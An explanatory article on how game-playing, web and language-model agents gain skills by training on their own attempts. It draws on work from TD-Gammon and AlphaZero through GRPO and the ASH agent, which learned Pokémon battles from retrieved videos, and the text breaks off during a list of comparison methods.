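# Self-improvement by agents that train on their own experience: when new skills appear that the starting model lacked

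## What it means for an agent to train on its own experience

An agent is a program that observes an environment, acts on it and observes the result. The environment may be a video game, a web browser or the workspace of a robot arm. Many agents get their abilities from human material such as text, recorded gameplay or an operator's demonstrations. An agent trains on its own experience when its developers record what it does and use the recordings to train its next version. A few such agents have gone from random moves to beating champion programs at board games. Others stop improving after some rounds of training, or only become more reliable at what they could already do. Researchers often ask where a new skill comes from. If the starting model seemed to lack the skill, the information behind it came from the agent's own attempts, from whatever judged them, from outside demonstrations,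 or from earlier training whose effects had not been visible.

### An agent that can walk but not fight

For example, an agent might play a role-playing game in which the player explores a map and occasionally meets an opponent. The agent receives the screen as input and presses one of eight buttons. It moves around the map well, but when a battle starts, it presses buttons more or less at random and loses.

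The model that chooses the buttons is the agent's policy. It is a probability distribution over the next action a given what the agent has observed, o, and is written π(a | o). On a forest path, it might assign 0.9 to "up" and divide the rest among the other seven buttons. The policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved copy of those weights, and the initial checkpoint is the copy from before any self-improvement. Each attempt produces a trajectory, the recorded sequence of screens and button presses o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, ….

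Developers could teach this agent to fight by behavioural cloning, which doesn't require the agent to try anything itself. They collect recordings of people who fight well and train the policy to copy the button the person pressed at each screen. Training lowers the sum of −log π(aₜ | o₁ … oₜ) over the recordings, which is small when the policy puts nearly all its probability on the recorded actions.

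Reinforcement learning provides no such answers. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, perhaps 1 for a won battle and 0 for a lost one, and training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the main difficulty, which is that the reward often arrives only at the end of a long sequence of actions, and the learner must then divide the credit among them. The problem is worse for a policy that never wins, because it receives only zeros, which give training no basis for favouring one button over another.

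### The loop, and what enters it from outside

In each round, the current policy attempts a set of tasks (win a battle, reach the next town), often many times each. A judge scores the trajectories or throws out the failures. Training on the resulting data adjusts the weights, and the updated policy makes the next round of attempts. Because it now behaves differently, it reaches situations that the old policy never met. For example, an agent that beats the first opponent can start recording battles with the second. This is bootstrapping, which means improving a model in rounds using data that its earlier version produced or selected. The definition includes loops that use the agent's recordings to pick out useful material that somebody else made.

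Outside information can enter the training at every step. People may write the list of tasks, or another model may propose them. The score may come from the rules of a game, an answer key, a human rater or a reward model, which is a model that scores how well an attempt met its goal. Developers can mix human demonstrations into the update. The agent also has pretrained knowledge before the first round begins. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a game-playing agent from Google DeepMind that is trained using one model to set tasks, another to act and a third to score the attempts. The acting model starts as a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and then trains on a mixture in which most of the gameplay comes from people. If such an agent learns to chop wood in a game that is new to it, it may already have known what an axe is for.

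These inputs differ greatly in how much information they can give a model. A verdict of "won" or "lost" carries at most one bit per attempt. A demonstration of a hundred-step fight with eight buttons can carry up to three hundred bits, since it records which button was pressed at every step. Training on verdicts alone therefore depends heavily on the model itself producing attempts worth approving.

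Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, uses a grid to show where each system's goals, feedback and updates come from. Each of these three parts can come from people who intervene while the loop runs, material that developers fixed beforehand, the environment, or the agent. Jiang calls a loop "self-evolving" only if it needs no people once it has started and the agent supplies at least one of the three parts. A robot policy that practises a fixed list of tasks against a fixed success check does not qualify, even if it trains only on its own trajectories. It still counts as bootstrapping, which is the wider term.

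An agent can also improve while its weights stay frozen. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold around them: prompts, memory, tools and control code. Changes to the scaffold are usually faster and easier to undo than changes to the weights. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) measured this kind of learning by letting agents store what they had learned in reusable artifacts that later instances inherited. Some frontier models made large and lasting gains, others stayed near or below their starting level, and gains often carried over only partly to unfamiliar conditions. Training in the strict sense changes θ, and all the loops described below do this.

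### A narrower meaning of "bootstrapping"

"Bootstrapping" has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, where it refers to updating one estimate using another. Many systems maintain a value estimate, which is a prediction of how well things will turn out from a given situation. The system can wait for the outcome and then correct the prediction, or it can correct each prediction towards the next one without waiting.

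Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon takes the second route. Its network reads the board at step t and outputs Yₜ, an estimate of the expected result. After each move, the weights w change by

Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ, with k running from 1 to t.

Here α sets the size of the step, ∇Yₖ is the change in the weights that would raise estimate k fastest, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back in the game the correction reaches. Suppose the network gives White a 50% chance of winning before a move and 60% after it. The update raises the earlier estimate before the winner is known. The real result replaces Yₜ₊₁ only when the game ends.

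Bootstrapping can mean updating value estimates using later estimates, or improving through self-play, and a program can do one without the other. TD-Gammon does both, learning from games in which it plays both sides. AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for chess, shogi and Go, does only the second. It trains its value estimate on the final result of each game and improves through successive generations of its own play.

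### From backgammon to the "era of experience"

Ren and colleagues trace learning from performance back at least to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959. TD-Gammon is a stronger example because its network started with random weights and so played randomly at first. Its early games could last several thousand steps, compared with 50 or 60 for human games, but every game ended with a winner, which gave the network a result to learn from. It learned elementary tactics within a few thousand games. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the raw board position played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had trained on expert games and used hand-made features of the board. TD-Gammon came close to matching the best human players only after Tesauro added those features and, in later versions, more training and a shallow search.

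AlphaZero needed no such features. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules and a randomly initialised network with two outputs, a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. Before each move, a search guided by the network explores possible continuations. Training then shifts the network's move probabilities towards the search's choices and its estimate towards the actual result, and the updated network plays the next games. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours of training, and the finished version lost none of their 100 games. The method relies heavily on the rules, which let the search simulate any line of play exactly and score every finished game without error. The resulting skill is also narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026) points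 out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

In AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, a newly trained player took over generating games only if it beat the previous best by a margin of 55%. AlphaZero dropped this explicit selection step and always used the latest weights.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) brought the loop to reasoning in language models. It started with GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, a large set of problems with answers, and a few worked examples. The model writes out its reasoning for each problem, the filter keeps the reasoning that ends in the correct answer, and the model is trained on what remains. The improved model then tries the problems again. On two-digit addition, GPT-J began below 1%; after 16 rounds, its overall accuracy on sums of one to five digits was 89.5%. Problems that the model always fails add nothing to this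 loop, so *STaR* gave the model the answers to those problems, asked for reasoning that led to them, and trained on the result as if there had been no hint. This brought in outside information through the judge's answer key. The starting model also needed some ability, since the smaller GPT-2 could not start improving this way even on arithmetic.

In the same year, *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent on other people's experience. Online videos of Minecraft show what players saw but not which keys they pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore paid contractors to play while software logged their keys, and used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model (IDM), which infers an action from the frames before and after it. Access to later frames makes this far easier than choosing an action in advance. The IDM labelled about 70,000 hours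 of video, and behavioural cloning on those labels produced a policy that could chop trees and craft simple items. This was not bootstrapping, because people had generated all the data and the IDM stayed fixed, but it provided a component for later loops, in which an agent's own play can train the IDM.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make the general case for training agents on their own experience, which they define as data from the agent's interaction with its environment. They argue that high-quality human data is running out and that imitation cannot produce discoveries that no human has yet made, while experience keeps improving as the agent does. They also want rewards to come from measured consequences, because if an expert judges a plan before anyone has tried it, the agent cannot learn strategies that the expert undervalues.

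Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. This is good evidence that an agent can use experience to expand a set of human examples a thousandfold. It is weaker evidence for open-ended tasks, because a formal proving system checks each proof mechanically and few activities can be checked that way. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning did not extend from simulators with one clear reward to messier problems. They expect richer actions and flexible, user-guided rewards to close this gap, but that is more a forecast and an agenda than a result.

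### Three meanings of "lacked"

When developers report that the initial checkpoint could not fight, they may mean that they never saw it win, that it wins too rarely to learn from its wins, or that it cannot win at all.

Whether a skill counts as "never observed" depends on how many times someone tested for it. Suppose a battle takes five correct menu choices in a row, with four options each time. A policy that chooses at random wins once in 1,024 battles on average, so a tester has about a 2% chance of seeing at least one win in 20 battles and a 62% chance in 1,000. If n independent attempts all fail, we can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 3/n. Schneider, Sun and colleagues (2026) make a "never observed" claim in *ASH* when they write that their agent's initial checkpoint showed no ability to battle in Pokémon Emerald.

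A skill is too rare to be useful when success is possible in principle but will not occur within any practical number of attempts. Baker and colleagues give an extreme example from Minecraft. To gather one log, a player already facing a tree must hold the attack for 60 consecutive actions, which a naive random policy does with probability (1/2)⁶⁰, about one in 10¹⁸. Their reinforcement-learning runs lasted roughly 14 billion frames. Even if every frame had started a new attempt, the chance of gathering a single log would have been about one in 80 million. The agent they trained from random weights never learned to collect logs reliably.

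Iron smelting, a later step in the same experiments, shows how easily a rare behaviour can be mistaken for an impossible one. The policy cloned from video never completed the whole smelting sequence on its own, but its training data included players using furnaces, and Baker and colleagues suspected it had a latent ability to smelt. With reinforcement learning, this policy progressed to mining iron ore and building furnaces, but no further. When they cloned early-game video before applying reinforcement learning, the resulting agent made iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The early-game video was a subset of the policy's original training data, and cloning it had only made existing behaviours more frequent. The first attempt therefore most likely failed because the policy was too unlikely to smelt iron during reinforcement learning to earn the reward for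 it.

Showing that an agent cannot perform a skill at all requires an argument based on the agent's design. Counting failures is not enough, since even a million of them are compatible with a success rate of one in a billion. A typical neural policy gives every button a probability above zero, so any finite sequence of presses could occur by luck. An argument from design can be conclusive. For example, the interface may have no attack button. Or the policy may receive only the last 30 seconds of play, in which case no setting of its weights lets it reliably use a password that appeared an hour earlier.

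Experiments can show that a skill was not observed in the starting model, or that it was too rare to find in a given number of attempts. Researchers narrow the second claim by sampling many attempts per task. If an agent can fight after training, that shows its network can hold the skill, but not whether the initial checkpoint would have won one battle in a thousand or one in 10¹⁸.

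## How training on successful attempts changes a policy

The simplest way to turn an agent's attempts into training data is to discard the failures and train the agent to imitate the rest, which is behavioural cloning with the agent's own successes as the demonstrations. *STaR* did this with written reasoning, and the same method works on robots. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) uses a typical version as a baseline. A robot policy runs 30 episodes of a simulated task, and the simulator detects which ones succeed. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) then makes the actions in those episodes more likely. The updated policy runs 30 new episodes of the same task.

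### The idealised update

Let π(τ) be the probability that the current policy produces the trajectory τ, and let R(τ) be 1 if τ succeeds and 0 if it fails. The success rate p is the sum of π(τ)R(τ) over all trajectories. Once the failures are gone, τ makes up this share of the remaining data:

π′(τ) = π(τ) R(τ) / p.

With unlimited data, a network flexible enough to fit it exactly, and an environment without chance events, behavioural cloning gives a policy that produces trajectories in exactly these proportions. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls the method success conditioning.

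The update removes every failure and makes every success 1/p times as likely. In the earlier example of a menu battle, which a random policy wins once in 1,024 attempts, the winning sequence becomes 1,024 times as likely. If the opponent always responds in the same way, one perfect round of training takes the agent from almost never winning to always winning. The update does not favour good wins over bad ones, though. In a longer battle, a win that wasted ten turns would become more likely by the same factor as a clean win.

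Most battles also involve chance. The probability of a trajectory then depends on the game's random events as well as the policy's choices, and training can change only the choices. Russo points out that a policy can copy the actions from a lucky attempt but cannot re-create the luck. For a single decision, the update becomes

π′(a | o) = π(a | o) Q(o, a) / V(o),

where V(o) is the current policy's chance of eventual success from this point, and Q(o, a) is its chance if it takes action a first. Actions with better-than-average prospects become more likely.

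Suppose a policy makes one choice per battle, between a weak attack that wins 20% of the time and a strong attack that wins 60% of the time. If it picks each half the time, it wins 40% of its battles, and three quarters of those wins come from the strong attack. A policy trained to copy the wins therefore picks the strong attack 75% of the time and wins 50% of its battles. A second round of training raises the win rate to 56%, a third raises it to just under 59%, and further rounds bring it closer to 60%.

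Brun and Sun (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeated exact updates approach a ceiling of this kind in a broad class of decision problems. The ceiling is the best result available from actions that the initial policy already takes with some probability. A third attack that always won would stay at zero probability if the initial policy never chose it, since multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. The proof also excludes situations from which the initial policy never succeeds, because V(o) is zero there and the update would require dividing by it.

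A policy improves faster when its success depends more on which actions it chooses. Russo proved that the proportional gain from one exact update is at least the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the actions' success chances to their average. In the example, the standard deviation is 20 percentage points and the average is 40%, so the success rate rises by a quarter, from 40% to 50%. The gain is much smaller when the options are nearly equal. With two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible improvement. A policy that always makes the same choice gains nothing, because there is no variation to select from.

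These limits also apply beyond filtering. Russo shows that if developers collect fresh attempts after each small training step, filtering's update points in the same direction as that of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts the weights to raise expected reward.

### Why a network can do better than the formula

A neural policy rarely gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so the exact update could in principle make even a very unlikely action likely. Suppose the attack that always wins starts with a probability of one in a million. After 26 exact rounds, the policy would choose it more than half the time. But an exact update assumes that every success, however rare, appears in the data in proportion to its probability. An agent that plays 1,000 battles per round has only a 0.1% chance of trying this attack in the first round. If it never does, training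 has no example of the attack to copy, and making other actions more likely tends to make this one even less likely.

The formula also treats each trajectory as a separate entry in a table. A network stores all its behaviour in the same weights, so training on one trajectory changes the probability of others, including some that have never occurred. Suppose an agent wins an easy battle by making one correct choice from a menu of four, and a hard battle by making five such choices. At first it wins a quarter of its easy battles, and training on those wins raises its chance of choosing correctly to 80%. Choosing correctly is the primitive skill here, meaning the component ability from which the longer skill is built. If the hard battle's screens look similar enough for that skill to transfer, the agent's chance of winning a hard battle rises from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 3, even though it has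 never won one.

Because skills share weights, training on one kind of success may also weaken an ability that the data does not exercise. Russo's analysis mostly leaves aside the effects of limited data and of networks that only approximate the ideal update. The proofs therefore neither rule out a network gaining a skill it has never shown nor explain how it would.

### Groups of attempts and the all-failed group

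Filtering ignores failures. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method for language models and agents, uses them for comparison. The policy attempts the same task G times, and attempt i receives a reward rᵢ. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the standard formula for its advantage, a measure of how much better it did than the rest of its group:

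Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. In practice, a tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. GRPO also limits how much credit an update can earn by moving an action's probability away from its old value.

Suppose one attempt in a group of eight succeeds and earns a reward of 1, while the others fail and earn 0. The success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if all eight succeed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves this for any group with equal rewards, and treats the all-failed group as the more important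 case because the policy has not yet produced a success to learn from. Some versions of GRPO include a term that keeps the policy close to an earlier model. That term can still change the weights, but it carries no information about which attempt was better.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group contains at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)^G.

For a task with success probability p = 0.001, a group of 8 attempts contains a success only 0.8% of the time, and a group of 64 about 6% of the time. A group needs 693 attempts to have an even chance of containing one. Larger groups make it more likely that a particular task yields a training signal, but the agent still needs 1,000 attempts per success on average.

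GRPO makes good use of rare successes. A single success in a group of 64 has an advantage of about 7.9, three times that of a single success in a group of eight. If a batch contains 1,000 tasks, each with a success probability of 0.001, about eight of them will produce a success even with groups of eight. But as *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) points out, when the success probability is exactly zero, no amount of sampling provides a signal.

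GRPO learns most reliably from tasks of intermediate difficulty. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that when the success rate is between 20% and 80%, at least 83% of groups should contain both successes and failures, a figure that matches groups of eight attempts. Outside this range, groups in which every attempt earns the same reward become more common. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trained agents to operate phone interfaces, such groups persisted throughout training and tended to become more frequent. When a policy becomes consistently right on some tasks and consistently wrong on others, neither set of tasks provides a training signal.

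*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that checkpoints tended to perform worse when they failed every attempt on a larger share of problems (r = −0.86). This is only weak evidence that such problems hold training back, because a worse model would fail every attempt on more problems anyway.

Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the hard problems in *Max Out GRPO Signal* at pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 16 independent attempts succeeds. The paper proposes giving the model the first part of a solution and adjusting the length of this prefix until the model sometimes finishes correctly. Many problems that had given no training signal then became learnable. Here the prefix supplies information that the model's own attempts had not.

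### Successes as examples in the prompt

An agent can also reuse its successes without changing its weights. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, gave an agent based on GPT-4o-mini a database of trajectories. At each decision, the agent retrieves the stored trajectories most similar to its current situation and receives the relevant parts as examples in its prompt. The database starts with a few human-provided trajectories, and the agent adds its own successful ones as it works through a set of training tasks. The method discards failures because it cannot separate their good steps from their bad ones.

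Sarukkai and colleagues tested the agent on separate tasks in three environments. In ALFWorld, a household described in text, the agent finds and moves objects. In Wordcraft it combines elements to make new ones, and in InterCode-SQL it writes database queries. Just accumulating successful attempts raised the success rate from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld, from 55% to 64% on Wordcraft and from 75% to 79% on InterCode-SQL.

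They then improved the database by copying the best-performing collections and keeping the trajectories that had proved most useful as examples. This mattered because a trajectory can succeed despite bad decisions. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the curated data, which allows a direct comparison between putting experience in the prompt and putting it in the weights.

| Agent | ALFWorld | Wordcraft | InterCode-SQL |
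|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 73% | 55% | 75% |
| With its own successes in the prompt | 89% | 64% | 79% |
| With curated successes in the prompt | 93% | 69% | 82% |
| Fine-tuned on the curated successes | 96% | 74% | 79% |
| Human examples only, up to five attempts | 96% | 72% | 82% |

Fine-tuning did better than retrieving stored examples in two environments and worse in the third, with differences of three to five points, so neither method has a clear advantage here. They differ more in how developers can use them. Developers can move stored examples to a different model and delete bad ones, but the model has to read the retrieved examples each time it acts, and only a few of them influence any one decision. Fine-tuning lets every example affect the weights, but it is harder to remove the effect of a single trajectory afterwards.

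The last row of the table shows that the agent trained only on human examples could already reach about the same success rates as the improved agent if it had five attempts at each task. Most of the improvement therefore looks like amplification, which means that training made the agent more reliable at things it could already sometimes do. The overall rates can't confirm this for every task, because two agents can score the same while solving different tasks.

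The human examples also mattered, even though there were only a handful. When Sarukkai and colleagues started the Wordcraft agent with an empty database, it improved as its successes accumulated, but after 4,000 training tasks it still had not caught up with the agent that started with the human trajectories.

### What repeated rounds bring

Even with perfect data, the idealised update gives diminishing returns. In the example with two attacks, the win rate rises by ten percentage points in the first round, six in the second and less than three in the third. As the policy settles on its best action, its attempts vary less, so the filter has less to select from. Real updates also sometimes make the policy worse, which exact updates should never do.

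In an early study of web agents, *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve at Web Agent Tasks* (Patel, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2024), Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat attempted the 812 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use shopping sites, maps, forums and other websites. A filter that did not use the correct answers removed attempts that caused an error or in which the model gave up, leaving 58. Fine-tuning on these raised the success rate from 7.14% to 8.87%, and adding tasks and solutions that the model had invented raised it to 9.36%. Training on the invented material alone lowered the rate from 7.14% to 6.16%.

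To test whether the model had learned anything new, Patel and colleagues sorted the tasks into 136 abilities and counted an ability as present if the model solved at least one non-trivial task of that kind. Training on the 58 filtered attempts added nine abilities and removed four. For example, the model could now measure the walking distance between two places but could no longer subscribe to a shop's newsletter. Training on the mixture that included invented tasks added ten and removed five.

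These counts are better evidence of change than an average score, but they exaggerate how much the model learned and forgot. The model chose its actions partly at random and rarely succeeded, so one lucky or unlucky attempt could make it seem to gain or lose an ability. The best mixture solved only 18 more tasks than the original model. The training attempts also came from the same tasks used in the evaluation, so the results do not show how well the gains would transfer to new tasks.

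A second round of training brought no further gain. Patel and colleagues used the model trained on its own filtered attempts to collect a larger dataset of 131 attempts, then trained it again. The success rate fell from 8.87% to 8.37%, a difference of about four tasks, and the number of abilities fell from 26 to 23. In the larger dataset, 25% of the attempts had actually succeeded, compared with 43% in the first round.

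A more recent experiment found a similar pattern without training any weights. In *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used recorded trajectories to write and revise a set of skills that an agent could consult during later tasks. Each skill contained instructions and sometimes executable scripts. They ran three rounds with three models on six benchmarks, in areas including office documents, mathematics and software engineering. They used the same trajectories in every round, and the test tasks were separate from those that produced the skills.

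The first round raised scores by an average of 8.3 percentage points across the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, while the second and third rounds together added only about 0.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on AutomationBench, a benchmark of business workflows, rose from 14.3% to 27.6% in the first round, then to 28.2% and 28.9% in the next two. On spreadsheet tasks, its score rose from 16.8% to 26.9% and stayed there.

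The agent had no new attempts to learn from after the first round, so this experiment measures how much more it can learn from the same data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that continued improvement may require fresh experience. A loop that collects new attempts can get past this limit if the improved policy reaches new situations or solves tasks that the earlier policy failed. Patel and colleagues collected new attempts but saw no benefit from the second round. Fresh data helps only if it contains successes that the earlier data lacked and the filter can detect them.

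### When every attempt fails

A group of failures can still contain useful information. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes eight failed attempts at a problem for which the model could run code. Four used their whole text allowance without running any code, and a fifth ran out after one failed call. The other three ran code until they reached the limit of eight turns, but ended up with a wrongly designed algorithm. Under GRPO, all eight receive the same reward, so these differences don't affect the update.

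*Self-Retrospection Distillation* instead shows a teacher model what the failures revealed, then uses that teacher to train the policy. Zhao and colleagues also learn from failures, but they look for the earliest clear mistake and the smallest correction that the record supports. Both methods replace a simple "failed" label with an explanation of what went wrong. Only a model that can recognise the mistake can provide this explanation, so the explanation depends on that model's earlier training as well as on the attempts.

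Schneider and colleagues' Pokémon agent showed no ability to battle at first, yet it later learned to fight. If such an agent loses every battle it records, a filter that keeps only wins leaves an empty dataset, and GRPO with a reward only for winning has no differences in reward to learn from. If the update needs successes, how can a skill arise before any have been observed?

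## How an agent learned to fight in Pokémon Emerald and The Legend of Zelda

An agent that has never won can learn to win by copying other players' wins. ASH, an agent built by Schneider and colleagues, does this when it gets stuck in a game by finding YouTube videos of people playing the same part and training on what they did. The policy never copies the agent's own play, but ASH uses recordings of that play to search for the videos and to train a second model to infer which buttons the people pressed.

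Schneider and colleagues tested ASH on two Game Boy Advance games. In Pokémon Emerald, the player walks around a map and fights turn-based battles by choosing attacks from a menu. In The Legend of Zelda: The Minish Cap, the player fights in real time with a sword and shield and solves puzzles between fights. ASH receives only the screen images, without any reward, and chooses a button every quarter of a second.

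### Inferring the buttons from the video

Like VPT, ASH infers button presses with an inverse dynamics model (IDM). VPT trained its IDM on paid contractors' play. *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) had already shown how an agent could produce that training data itself. The agent acts at random and records each action and the situations before and after it. It trains an IDM on these records, uses it to infer an expert's actions from recordings that lack them, and then copies the expert. In an extended version, the agent also tries out its new policy, retrains the IDM on the new recordings, and repeats the process until the policy stops improving. ASH has the same structure, except that it also searches for its own demonstrations.

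The agent's recordings don't need to contain any successes. If the agent presses "down" in a battle menu and the cursor moves down, the IDM learns what pressing "down" looks like, even if the agent then loses the battle.

An IDM also tends to need fewer labelled examples than a policy does. In *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the IDM's task being simpler and less random. To choose a good attack, a policy has to learn something about the opponent, while an IDM only has to detect which menu item the cursor moved to. And if half of all players turn left at a fork and half turn right, a policy can't reliably predict a player's choice from the view before the fork, but an IDM also sees the next frame, which shows which way the character went.

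Morin and colleagues also prove a useful limit. Let π* be the expert's policy, h* the ideal IDM for the expert's play, and ĥ the IDM that the agent actually learned. With unlimited video and a flexible enough network, cloning the labels from ĥ produces a policy π̂ for which

average KL(π* ‖ π̂) ≤ average KL(h* ‖ ĥ),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The averages cover the situations in the expert's play. The copied policy is therefore at least as close to the expert's as the learned IDM is to the ideal one, and better labels tighten this limit.

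ASH differs from the setting that Morin and colleagues analyse in one important way. They assume that the labelled examples come from the expert, while ASH's come from an agent that plays badly. Bayes' rule shows when this matters. Given the situations s and s′ before and after an action, the probability that the action was a is

h(a | s, s′) = P(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) / Σᵦ P(s′ | s, b) π(b | s),

where the sum covers all buttons b, and π is the policy that generated the IDM's training data. If only one button could have led from s to s′, then π cancels out and a clumsy agent's records give the right label. If two buttons could have done so, the label depends on how often the agent pressed each of them, which may differ from what the person in the video tends to press. In Pokémon Emerald, the A and B buttons are often impossible to tell apart from the screen. A wrong label does little harm if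 both buttons have the same effect, but more if the difference only shows up later.

Other developers have used IDMs to turn more kinds of video into training data. *D2E* (2025) trained one IDM on recordings from many desktop environments so that it could label YouTube videos of games absent from its training data. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) infers clicks, drags, scrolls and typing from screen recordings of people using computers. *D2E* drew on more than 2,600 hours of recorded human input, whereas ASH's IDM needs no recordings of people's button presses.

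### One round of the loop

Schneider and colleagues found it inefficient to start from random weights, so both of ASH's models had some training before the first round. The IDM trained for three GPU hours on random button presses from the start of the game. The policy, a network with 1.2 billion parameters, trained for nine GPU hours on YouTube videos that matched the game's opening, so the initial checkpoint had already been trained to imitate some human play.

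Four agents then play at once with the same policy, each in its own copy of the game. A timer measures how long each agent has gone without reaching a new "key moment", such as choosing a first Pokémon or challenging a gym leader (one of the game's bosses). To find these moments without human labels, ASH uses DINOv2, an existing image model, to turn frames from the videos into vectors, with similar images getting similar vectors. It then groups the vectors into clusters. A cluster counts as a key moment only if it contains frames from at least 30 videos. An agent reaches a new key moment when its screen matches one of these clusters for the first time.

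If any of the four agents goes 20 minutes without reaching a new key moment, all four stop and the search for videos begins. So ASH's measure of progress also comes from human play, because an agent counts as progressing when it reaches scenes that many players had recorded.

The search covers about 22,000 videos for Pokémon and 17,000 for Zelda, which Schneider and colleagues collected using lists of search terms such as "pokemon emerald full walkthrough". ASH compares frames from an agent's recording with frames sampled every two seconds from each video. To score an 18-minute stretch of video, ASH matches each of its sampled frames in turn to the most similar frame of the agent's recording that hasn't already been matched, then adds up the similarities. A video's score is that of its best stretch. Because each of the agent's frames can match only once, a video can't score highly just by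 containing many copies of one common image. ASH takes the 100 best videos for each agent and combines the four sets.

Next, ASH retrains the IDM on the four agents' recordings, which include their button presses, and on some additional random play. In 20 minutes of being stuck, an agent records 4,800 button presses. The updated IDM then labels the retrieved videos with the buttons it infers, and the policy trains on them by behavioural cloning. ASH trains on whole videos, including the parts that don't resemble the agent's recording. The search finds videos of people in the agent's situation, and the rest of each video shows what they did next.

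The four agents then carry on from where they stopped. Unlike in SIMA 2, no other model sets them tasks or scores their attempts.

### The battle with Zigzagoon

Early in Pokémon Emerald, the player has to use a newly acquired Pokémon to rescue a professor from a wild Zigzagoon. ASH's initial policy reached this battle but could not use the menu to give its Pokémon an order. Going 20 minutes without finding a new key moment triggered a round of training. The search returned videos of players fighting battles, the IDM labelled their button presses, and the policy trained on them. When play resumed, ASH attacked, defeated the Zigzagoon and continued through the game.

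The initial policy had probably already trained on videos of this battle. Its training videos matched the opening of the game, and half the videos in the collection last at least 20 minutes. In five online walkthroughs, players took about 15 minutes on average to complete the rescue. But the IDM that labelled those early videos had trained only on random presses from the game's starting point, which would rarely have led to a battle, so its labels for the battle menu were probably poor. If so, the first round mainly added the agent's own unskilled button presses in the battle menu, rather than footage of people fighting. The IDM could learn from those presses what each button did there.

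### How well it learned to fight

Schneider and colleagues tested successive checkpoints in randomised battles to see whether ASH had learned to battle in general or was just repeating sequences of actions from walkthroughs.

| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battles won | 0% | 40% | 62.5% | 80.7% | 92.1% | 95.4% |

These results are good evidence that ASH learned a reusable skill, since a fixed sequence of buttons would be unlikely to win so many varied battles. ASH also improved steadily, whereas the web agents of Patel and colleagues stopped improving after one round. Each round of ASH adds new human videos and better labels, so the agent can learn from more than its own successes.

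The figures are less informative about how completely the initial checkpoint lacked the skill, because Schneider and colleagues do not give the number of battles. If the initial checkpoint won none of 100 battles, its true win rate would be below about 3%, with 95% confidence. If it won none of 10, the rate could be as high as 26%. They also do not report how strong the agent's Pokémon were in each test. Pokémon get stronger as they win battles, so if later checkpoints fought with more experienced teams, some of the improvement would have come from stronger Pokémon rather than a better policy.

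During normal play, ASH won 87% of its battles after the fourth hour. That figure covers whatever opponents the agents happened to meet, so it is not directly comparable with the test scores.

The evidence from Zelda is thinner. ASH killed enemies with its sword in 75% of trajectories, which would be nine of the 12 in the main evaluation. Schneider and colleagues saw no sword kills from the initial checkpoint or any other method they tested. The 75% figure shows that most runs acquired the behaviour, but not how often ASH won the fights it started.

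### Progress through the games

Schneider and colleagues used published walkthroughs to define 12 milestones in each game for comparing ASH with other agents. The Pokémon milestones run from leaving home to beating the first gym leader, and the Zelda milestones from getting a sword to solving a puzzle with a magic cap that shrinks the player. ASH does not see these milestones.

They compared it with four other methods:

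- Voyager with Opus 5 uses an Anthropic language model that writes and edits a library of code for its own skills. The model's weights do not change.
- Behavioural cloning uses ASH's network without its long-term memory and trains it once.
- VPT uses the earlier Minecraft method, also with a single period of training.
- The Retrieval-augmented Embodied Agent (RAEA) looks up a new 32-second example of human play every 32 seconds.

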